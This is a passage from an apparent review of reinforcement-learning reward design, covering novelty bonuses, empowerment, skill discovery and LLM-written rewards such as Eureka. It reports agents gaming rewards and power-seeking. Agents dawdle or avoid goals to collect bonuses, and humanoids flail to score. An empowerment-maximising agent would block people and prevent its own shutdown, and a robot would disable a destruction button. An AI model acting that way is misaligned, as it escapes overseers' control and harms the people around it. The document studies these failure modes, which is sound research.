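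$$1 - \gamma^t < \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k\,\frac{\alpha}{n+k+1}.$$

The left side is what the agent loses by reaching the goal later, and the right side is what it gains from the bonus. Suppose $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.025$, and the agent is on its first visit to the square. By waiting one step, it loses 0.005 and gains $0.025/2 = 0.0125$. The next two steps add 0.0083 and 0.0063, so they are also worth taking. At the fourth step, the gain drops to 0.005 and no longer exceeds the loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the agent would lose 0.01 by waiting one step and gain only 0.0025, so it should go straight to the goal.

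This incentive would fade if the counts covered the whole of training, but it is permanent because they reset every episode. A smaller $\alpha$ removes the incentive but also helps less with exploration.

### What the information is worth

Lidayan and colleagues explain why novelty bonuses sometimes work and sometimes fail by asking how an ideal learner would explore. They use a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the learner does not know which environment it is in but has a prior belief about which ones are likely. Its full state consists of the physical state $s$ and the history $h$ of everything it has observed. The best learning algorithm takes into account what it will learn from each action when choosing what to do.

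For example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides food worth 21. A nearby bush has better food in 10% of cases, but looking there reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. An ideal learner looks only if it gives future food enough weight, so visiting the bush isn't always worthwhile, even though it is always new.

If $V^*(s,h)$ is the best expected return from that full state and $h_0$ is the history before the agent has learned anything, then

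$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

Novelty bonuses substitute for the first term, the value of information. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves less to search. Watching static adds new observations to the agent's history but doesn't raise its future return, so the value of information is zero. The second term covers hints such as being near the goal, which the designer knows from the start is valuable.

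This framework also suggests a safer kind of bonus. The designer assigns a potential $\phi(h)$ to the whole history and rewards its discounted change, $\gamma\phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)$. These rewards cancel when summed, as they do for an ordinary potential, so the bonus never changes which learning algorithm is best. To show that it also preserves which policies are best for the agent to finally learn, Lidayan and colleagues require that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, after which it can give no policy more than a negligible advantage.

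They tried this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had pulled. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 levers already tried, pulling a new one gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 51 - 50 = -4.1$ and pulling an old one gives $0.9 \times 50 - 50 = -5$, so new levers are better by 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives the same shaping reward of −10, and the levers differ only in their real reward. The agent learned to pull the right lever every time. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, it kept switching between that lever and others.

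They also tested Mountain Car. When they gave the car a bonus for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential did not change the best policy, but it did not help either, perhaps because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to build up speed. Using a smoothed version of the *greatest* distance so far solved both problems, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

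Prediction errors do not fit this form directly, because they rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting such a bonus into two parts. The first would be an ordinary potential equal to a fixed model's error in each state, and an agent cannot gain by staying in a state with a high potential. The second would reward increases in a learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching static could not raise indefinitely.

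### Taking the bonus back

Another way to keep the best policy is to pay any novelty bonus as usual and deduct it later. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues call their method *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM). If the bonuses in an episode of $N$ steps are $F_0, F_1, \ldots$, the agent receives each of them until the last step, when it instead receives

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n.$$

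Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first two steps of a three-step episode earn bonuses of 0.5 and 0.25. Their discounted sum is 0.725. The deduction at the third step is $0.725/0.81 \approx 0.895$, which discounting reduces to 0.725, so the bonuses add nothing to the return. They can still guide the agent early in training, before it has learned to expect the deduction. A second version first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. Without this step, the agent may at first learn that places near the end of an episode are bad, including the goal.

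Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the whole reward for what an agent learns in an episode, because that knowledge is still useful afterwards. The method also requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, which rules out some rewards for keeping options open.

*Generalised reward matching* (GRM), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues developed from PBIM, lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus. With a delay of $D$ steps, the usual payment is $F_t - \gamma^{-D}F_{t-D}$, and whatever remains comes off at the end. They tested it in DoorKey with the settings that made waiting worthwhile. An episode could last up to 640 steps. These are the results, using the versions that subtract the average bonus:

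| Training reward | Training steps needed (millions) | Average length of an episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Did not learn | 634.8 steps |
| With the count bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 steps |
| With PBIM | 1.26 | 51.2 steps |
| With GRM, delay of 10 | 1.19 | 38.0 steps |
| With GRM, delay of 1 | 1.67 | 37.5 steps |

With the plain bonus, the agent could learn the task but took about 24 more steps than with GRM. With PBIM without the averaging, it never learned the task. In a second test, where the agent had to walk along a cliff, it needed no bonus to explore. It found the best route after about 500 episodes with the task reward alone, but took about 4,000 to get comparable results when RND was added. With GRM and a delay of 1, it reached the best route in every run.

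### Back in Montezuma's Revenge

These corrections did much worse in the larger game. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that agents with PBIM never scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, canceling an early bonus takes a final deduction about $1/0.99^{4500}$ times as large, which is a factor of more than $10^{19}$. These penalties ended learning almost immediately, and the agents stood still. GRM with a delay of 1 avoided this but scored significantly below plain RND. Gradually removing the bonus, as in policy invariant explicit shaping, worked well at first, but scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training.

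Their own method, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions look good. It uses separate estimates of future points and future bonuses. Let $V_E$ and $V_I$ be the expected returns in points and bonuses from the current state, $Q_E$ the expected return in points after a particular action, and $V_I'$ the expected return in bonuses from the next state. If the action is worse than usual in points ($Q_E < V_E$), the correction to its bonus $F$ is

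$$F_2 = \min\bigl(0,\; (V_E - Q_E) - (F + \gamma V_I' - V_I) - \epsilon\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. For instance, if an action costs 0.2 in expected points but gains 0.5 in expected bonuses, the method reduces its bonus by just over 0.3, so that the action no longer looks better than usual. If the cost were 0.6, the bonus would not change the ranking and would stay as it was. A matching rule raises the bonus of an action that is good for points but would otherwise look bad.

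Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS lets total bonuses differ between actions. But the proof assumes accurate estimates, which an agent doesn't have early in training. If the agent has never found any points beyond a door, it may underestimate the value of going through, and the correction could then remove the bonus that would have led it there. The researchers therefore also tried phasing the correction in during training. Over 20 runs of each method, this version scored significantly higher than plain RND ($p = 0.038$). All versions of ADOPS did better than the older corrections, so preserving the best policy doesn't have to reduce exploration. However, the guarantee applies to the policy at the end of successful learning, and none of these agents had fully learned the game.

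### When new places lead to points

The designers of these bonuses did not need to know where the keys were or what the skulls did. They assumed that an agent looking for new observations would tend to come across rewards. Montezuma's Revenge fits this assumption well, because seeing a new room usually means getting past a trap or using a key. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on RND without rewarding them for points, the agents regularly found more than half the rooms, and with the best settings four runs out of five peaked at 6,700 points.

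The designers had to decide what counted as new and how much to reward it. They also had to know something about randomness in the game, since a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen failed when the game randomly repeated the agent's actions. They could see the failure in the game score, which was separate from the bonus, and they learned its cause by watching the agent play.

The assumption fails near the end of the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors closed. But opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the RND agent's novelty reward for saving keys was too small to offset the lost points. Burda and colleagues report that the agent rarely found the right strategy.

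## Robots with no task: rewards for control and variety

In Montezuma's Revenge, the novelty bonus helped with an existing task, because new rooms tended to lead to points. When the designer doesn't yet know what the agent will have to do, the agent can learn a range of behaviours without a task reward, and the designer can pick from them later. Researchers call this *unsupervised skill discovery*. In the best-known example, *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), simulated bodies learned to run, jump and flip, although none of these behaviours was specified in the reward.

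### A reward for being recognisable

Their method, DIAYN, rewards the agent for behaving in a way that shows which of its skills it is using. A skill is whatever the policy does when it receives a particular label. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a label $z$ at random, say a number from 1 to 50, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy receives the label along with the state, and acts.
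3. A classifier looks at each state the agent reaches, guesses the label, and learns from its mistakes.
4. The policy receives the following reward and learns to earn more of it:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label, which is 0.02. If the classifier guesses at random, the reward is 0. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the reward is $\ln(0.5/0.02) \approx 3.22$, and if it is certain, the reward is about 3.91. At first the labels mean nothing. But if the agent happens to go left slightly more often under label 7, the classifier learns this, and going left under label 7 then earns a higher reward.

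The term $\log p(z)$ is the same at every step, but without it no reward would ever be above zero. The agent would then do best to end each episode as soon as possible, for example by falling over. Eysenbach and colleagues add that a designer can drop the term in tasks like Mountain Car, where finishing quickly is desirable. Deciding whether to include it therefore requires some knowledge of the environment.

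The classifier sees only states, not actions, because an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move. The agent also earns a small bonus for acting randomly. This bonus pushes the skills apart, because a skill with random movements is recognisable only if it stays well away from the states that other skills visit. Every skill label remains equally likely to be drawn throughout training. An earlier method learned to draw the more varied skills more often, which left the others with no chance to improve, and the effective number of skills fell by a factor of about ten.

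### What the bodies learned

| Simulated body | Skills found without a task reward |
|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Balancing at different points on the track, sometimes while moving back and forth |
| Mountain Car | Several ways of getting up the hill |
| Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner | Running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flips, falling over |
| Hopper, a single leg | Balancing, hopping forwards and backwards, diving |
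| Ant, a four-legged walker | Jumping, walking in curves, flipping onto its back |

The standard task for the last three bodies is to move forward quickly. Many of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on it, but a hopper can score 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode. Standard algorithms trained on the task itself reach 1,000 to 3,000. The ant never learned to walk in a straight line, and its skills scored at most about what an untrained ant gets for doing nothing.

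Eysenbach and colleagues then reused the skills in three ways. First, they took the best skill for each standard task and continued training it on the task reward. All three robots learned faster than from scratch, although the comparison didn't count the steps spent discovering the skills. Leaving those steps out is fair if practice is easy to get and only the task reward is hard to get, or if many tasks share the same skills.

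Second, they trained another policy to choose which skill to use next. The half-cheetah had to jump hurdles 25 cm high, and the ant had to visit five points in order, with a reward of 1 at each. The policy chose a skill every 10 steps for the half-cheetah and every 100 for the ant, and it did better than three standard algorithms, one of which used an exploration bonus. Third, they used the classifier to find the skill that best matched an expert's movements. The half-cheetah could imitate standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not doing a handstand.

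### Measuring control in bits

DIAYN's reward is, on average, a lower bound on the *mutual information* between skills and states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that maximising this mutual information amounts to maximising the *empowerment* of an agent whose actions are the skills.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), proposed empowerment as a general measure of how much control an agent has. It is the most information that the agent's next $n$ actions can carry about what its sensor will report afterwards:

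$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

where $A$ is the sequence of actions, $S'$ the later sensor reading, $I$ their mutual information, and $p(a)$ any way of choosing the actions at random. If actions have predictable results, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. On open floor, one step can leave it in any of five cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Over two steps it can reach 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so one step can reach only three cells, which gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. In a dead end, one step can reach two cells, which gives 1 bit. A robot that seeks empowerment will leave corners and dead ends for places with more ways out.

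The formula takes the maximum over ways of choosing actions so that redundant actions don't distort the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the agent chose each action equally often, the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits, because it would rarely take the one that leads elsewhere. But the agent can reliably reach two different states, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

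The intuition behind empowerment is that it is better to be prepared. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, expect most people to say it is better to own a corkscrew, even if they have no bottle to open. They describe empowerment as complementing curiosity. A curious agent leaves a place once it has nothing more to learn there, while an agent seeking empowerment stays if it has plenty of options.

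### Distinguishable but useless

Both rewards depend only on whether outcomes differ, not on whether the difference matters. Fifty skills that each hold one leg at a slightly different angle could earn DIAYN's full reward if the classifier could tell the angles apart. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to make skills distinguishable, and they added the bonus for randomness partly to counter this. Empowerment has the same weakness. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. If evolution selected for empowerment, the animal would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

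*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) adopts a definition under which an intrinsically motivated agent must have no prior information about what its observations mean. Such an agent therefore has no basis for treating crossing a room as more important than twitching a leg.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) later confirmed this problem in practice, reporting that methods based on mutual information usually learn static skills that cover few states. One remedy is to reward skills for reaching distant states as well as for differing from each other. METRA measures distance by the time needed to get from one state to another, so skills have to lead to states that take a while to reach. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) credits such methods with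 broader exploration.

Distance still doesn't make a skill useful, so many recent methods bring in human knowledge. Some use language to make skills differ in meaning, or examples of desired behaviour to keep them feasible. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains on reference motions, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses human feedback. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains each skill to control particular variables without disturbing the rest. These additions address the problem but partly give up the original aim of doing without such knowledge. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) still lists the amount of data required and poor generalisation as limitations of earlier methods.

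### An agent that seeks control for itself

Klyubin and colleagues noticed that people and states strive for money, power and control, and took this as evidence for their measure. The same tendency is a reason for concern in an artificial agent that shares its world with people. If a person stands next to the robot on the open floor and blocks one cell, the robot can reach four cells instead of five, and its empowerment falls from 2.32 to 2 bits. It would score higher if it kept people out of its way. Switching it off would reduce its empowerment to zero, so it would also have a reason to prevent that.

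An agent with an ordinary task may also seek control as a means of completing it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, cite theoretical work by Turner and Tadepalli suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping options open. But for an agent rewarded for empowerment, control is the goal, so finishing a task gives it no reason to stop. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about the reward, not on experiments in which such an agent took control from people.

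### Rewarding human empowerment

Ellis and colleagues instead trained a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment. If the next stretch of code is predictable, typing it gives the user little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write that part and stop where the user has a real choice to make.

To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of what came next. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. It needed no human ratings or information about what the programmer wanted. This probability is only a rough stand-in for empowerment, since it measures how predictable the text is and not what the programmer could do afterwards.

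In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other model, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were also about half as long and much less frequent, so some programmers may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. The study did not include a trained assistant with equally short suggestions, but the empowerment method beat several such assistants in tests with simulated programmers.

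Empowering one person can disempower another. Yang and colleagues built small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes, and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. In one case the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing the bystander would not have increased the user's empowerment.

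An assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped with it was worse for bystanders, at 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. Rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where it had previously fallen, and did not change it significantly in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

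### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Even with only one person to help, a robot that maximises human empowerment can favour useless options over real help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three time steps. The robot can help the person reach any of the goals, or it can block them all and switch on a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board on, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With real help, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or none of them, which gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, so the robot would offer the switches.

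The robot could instead be rewarded when the person's behaviour reveals their goal, much as DIAYN rewards behaviour that reveals the label, but this does not solve the problem either. Suppose an interface delivers what the person wants 90% of the time, and someone rewires it so that each of two goals produces the other's outcome. An observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well as before, but the person now never gets what they want. Swapping two labels in DIAYN is harmless because the labels are arbitrary.

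Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure a person's power by the goals they could achieve:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $C_g$ is the discounted probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they tried, and $\zeta$ (zeta) is a number above 1 that favours reliable options. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$. The useless switches add nothing.

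Heitzig and Potham predict that a robot with an objective built on this measure would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and avoid overwhelming people with options. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power than it gives people, for instance through research that only it can understand. These predictions come from theory and simple models, not experiments. The robot also needs a model of how people behave and a list of goals they might have, so a poor list would lead it to protect the wrong abilities.

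### What makes two behaviours different

The formulas for DIAYN and empowerment contain no task, but the designer still has to decide what the classifier or sensor can observe. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two actions differ only if the sensor reports the hands as well as the visible page.

The choice of sensor can change what the robot seeks. In one grid experiment, the robot can push a box. If the sensor reports the box's position, the robot's empowerment over five steps rises from 5.93 bits on open floor to as much as 7.79 near the box. If the sensor reports only the robot's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, and the robot has no reason to go near the box.

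Eysenbach and colleagues improved the ant's performance on the waypoint task by using a classifier that was given only the ant's centre of mass, so skills had to move the body to different places to be recognisable. To choose that input, the researchers had to know that the task was about getting somewhere. The training reward could not have revealed the ant's failure to walk straight, since a curved path is as recognisable as a straight one. The researchers found the failure only when they looked at the paths and scored the skills on running forward, a task they already had in mind.

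## Eureka: reward code written by language models

Singh and colleagues could test all 3,240 of their rewards in the Hungry–Thirsty gridworld because each consisted of only four numbers. A reward for a robot hand can combine positions, speeds and forces in too many ways to test them all, so a search needs a source of good candidates. Language models can propose them because a reward function is usually a short program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots and revise them based on how the trained robots performed.

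### How the search works

Eureka repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. The prompt leaves out any reward that came with the simulator.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Each returns a total and the separate terms that make it up.
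3. The system trains an agent on each reward that runs without errors.
4. A fitness function, written by people, scores the trained agents. The system keeps the reward whose agent scored highest.
5. GPT-4 receives this reward along with statistics from its training run, and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the search five times, so they tried up to 400 rewards per task. The search is an instance of the optimal reward problem in which a language model chooses the candidate rewards.

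*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from a later run of Eureka, with eight candidate rewards instead of 16. The task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. All eight rewards ran without errors, and each trained one agent for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of trials, and the worst never did. Eureka then showed the language model how the best reward's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training, and the model revised that reward. Some of the spread may be luck because each reward trained only one agent, but large differences between candidates are common. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs.

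The statistics in step 5 help the model work out which term to change. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had rewarded a running humanoid with $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where $v$ is its forward speed and $h$ the height of its torso. During training the first term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the second stayed near 3.3. The prompt advises rescaling any term that is much larger than the others, and changing or discarding any term that hardly moves. GPT-4 replaced the reward with

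$$e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a \rVert/5},$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the size of the robot's actions, so the last term discourages wasted effort. At a speed of 5, the first term had been worth about 148 and was now worth 2.7. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When the researchers withheld the statistics on separate terms and reported only fitness, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

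The search can continue even when GPT-4 explains its own code incorrectly. For a robot hand that had to turn an object, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast, equal to $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$ whenever the speed $\omega$ exceeded 5. This is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, perhaps by chance, since the search trained only one agent per reward. Eureka selects rewards by their results and does not check whether the code matches GPT-4's description.

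### Comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard exercises, like hovering a quadcopter or opening a cabinet. The other 20 needed two robot hands, for tasks such as throwing an object from one hand to the other or pouring from a kettle. Each task came with a fitness function and a reward that researchers had written by hand.

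Eureka's best reward did at least as well as the human one on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 83% of the total. To measure the size of the difference, the researchers calculated

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|},$$

where each word stands for the fitness of agents trained on that reward, and "Sparse" is the fitness function itself used as the reward. A value of 1 means that Eureka matched the human reward. The average was 52% better than that. The researchers limited each task's value to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extreme. One cabinet-opening reward, for instance, had a value of 11.98.

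Eureka was at a disadvantage in the comparison because the settings of the learning algorithm had been tuned for the human rewards. But it also had an advantage, since it chose among hundreds of rewards using the same fitness score that decided the comparison, while each task had only one human reward. The researchers trained five new agents on every final reward, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

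The search also improved human-written rewards when it started from them. Agents trained with a hand-written reward succeeded at the kettle task 11% of the time, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter for a task but are worse at turning them into a reward. This fits the gridworld experiment, in which over half the experts encoded the wrong task even though hunger and thirst were the only quantities available.

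The researchers' most striking demonstration was a simulated five-fingered hand that learned to spin a pen many times in a row. They decided to teach an easier task first, so they had Eureka use GPT-4 to write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy with the same reward but replaced the random targets with a fixed sequence of orientations that made up a spin. Policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single spin.

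### Comments from people

Some goals, such as running with a natural gait, are hard to express as a fitness function. For these, Ma and colleagues replaced the score and the statistics with typed comments from a person, and had GPT-4 write one reward at a time. The first reward for a running humanoid produced a series of squat jumps. After one comment, the humanoid alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck. After a second, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next revision dropped the earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it. The person had to read the code to make that request, but had needed only the video for the earlier ones.

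The researchers then showed 20 students the resulting gait and the one from Eureka's best automatic reward, which the search had selected for speed alone. A large majority preferred the first gait, even though it was a little slower.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built *Text2Reward* around comments of this kind. After each round of training, a user watches a video of the agent and says what is wrong, without seeing any code. Even without comments, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as or better than those trained on expert-written rewards in 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks.

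Comments helped in two further tests, in which the researchers acted as users. The researchers told a four-legged robot to lie down without specifying an orientation, and it lay down in the wrong one. A comment about its torso corrected this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% if the first reward was fairly good, but helped less if it was poor.

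### A vision model as the viewer

People cannot watch agents trained on hundreds of candidate rewards, so later systems pass videos of the agents to a vision model. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RDA. Its vision model divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each video from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains the scores. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise the reward code and the list of subtasks.

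In one test, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka's reward led the humanoid to throw or kick the package to the target. This counted as success, and nothing in Eureka's statistics showed that the humanoid had not followed the instruction. RDA's early rewards had a similar problem, as they led the humanoid to lean on the package with its torso. The vision model detected this, and the revised code multiplied the reward for forward movement by the contact value of whichever hand was pressing less firmly on the package. If one hand presses firmly (0.8) and the other not at all (0), the code multiplies by 0 rather than by the average of 0.4, so pushing with one hand earns no reward for forward movement.

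Over five rounds, RDA's rating for how well the humanoid followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka averaged 0.47, although RDA completed the tasks slightly less often. Another vision model, GPT-4.1, gave these ratings. They support the claim that watching the agent helps, but a flaw that both vision models tend to miss would not lower the rating.

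RDA does not use the benchmark's own score during its search, and neither does the method of Cardenoso and Caarls. They argue that Eureka still depends on people to define good performance, and they have a language model derive performance measures from a written description of the system and the goal. In their experiments, this did as well as Eureka or better. A person still has to check whether the derived measures leave out something important.

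### Fourteen methods in one framework

Other researchers have made the search more elaborate. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of reward terms that worked, so that a revision does not lose them. Its reported gains over earlier methods are 25.2% on locomotion tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) tunes each term separately with a statistical optimiser.

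In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a function that measures progress through the task. The system uses this function as a shaping potential, alongside a fixed reward for success. By the shaping theorem, the best policy stays the same even if the function measures progress poorly.

Each such paper uses its own tasks, models and training budget, which makes it hard to know which ideas matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addresses this with BIRD, a framework that breaks 14 published methods into interchangeable settings, such as how many rewards to write per round and what feedback to give. One of the 14 is a simplified version of Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search.

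The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks, divided into four sets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines members of each, did best in three sets of tasks, and RDA did best in the fourth. The rest performed similarly, except that the method that trained only four agents did worse, though by less than the researchers expected with a tenth of the training.

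They then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, across nine tasks. Most made no clear difference, including many that they had proposed themselves. Four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the agent from the point in training when it earned the most of that reward, instead of by the final agent;
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- ranking rewards by whether agents completed the task;
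- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation.

Next, they tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tested 24 combinations on four tasks and stopped when one, which they named ERA-U, beat RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. ERA-U adds five choices to RDA, including the first in the list above and a rule to keep the current best reward unless a new one beats it. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the *reference reward*, which is supplied with each simulator and isn't shown to the model writing the code. On the tabletop tasks, ERA-S uses the simulator's test for success. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and the order was the same without the four tasks used for development.

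This is good evidence that simple choices work well, although the comparison did not include MLREF and the other two recent methods above. The researchers also did not test whether the results depend on which language model writes the rewards.

In a test with a budget of 16 candidates, revising over several rounds gave about the same results as writing all 16 at once on seven of ten tabletop tasks. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst. The researchers think later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. As in the gridworld, a reward that trains an agent well need not resemble the one that defines success. The researchers measured each reward's distance from the reference reward, ignoring differences due only to potential-based shaping. Revision generally did not reduce this distance, and a smaller distance did not predict a better score.

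### High scores for strange movements

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips to find out whether high-scoring agents did what people wanted. Without knowing which method had produced each clip, they judged whether the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rank the clips identically, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

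| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at a table (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care robots (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Walking and crawling humanoids (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

In the tabletop tasks, a viewer can see whether a drawer is open or a button is down. Raters were too generous to the care robots, because an arm could reach the patient and hold a plausible pose without the tool touching the right place. They rated the humanoids far below their scores. The reference reward is based on upright posture and forward speed, but the raters did not regard the resulting movement as walking.

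Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available reference reward, but all nine flailed their limbs as they moved, and the raters judged them unnatural. To test whether this was a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward. The fault was therefore in the reference reward, and a search that ranks candidates by it will keep any reward function that produces such movement.

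The itch-scratching robot that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kN is a more serious case. It earned a high reference reward but did poorly on the simulator's separate reward for patients' preferences, so a better measure already existed here.

The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't establish what people in general consider natural. The raters agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). The result for the humanoids is more secure than one would expect from these correlations, because 70 of 73 ratings for naturalness were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in all of them. The correlation for the care robots is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

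### What a vision model can see

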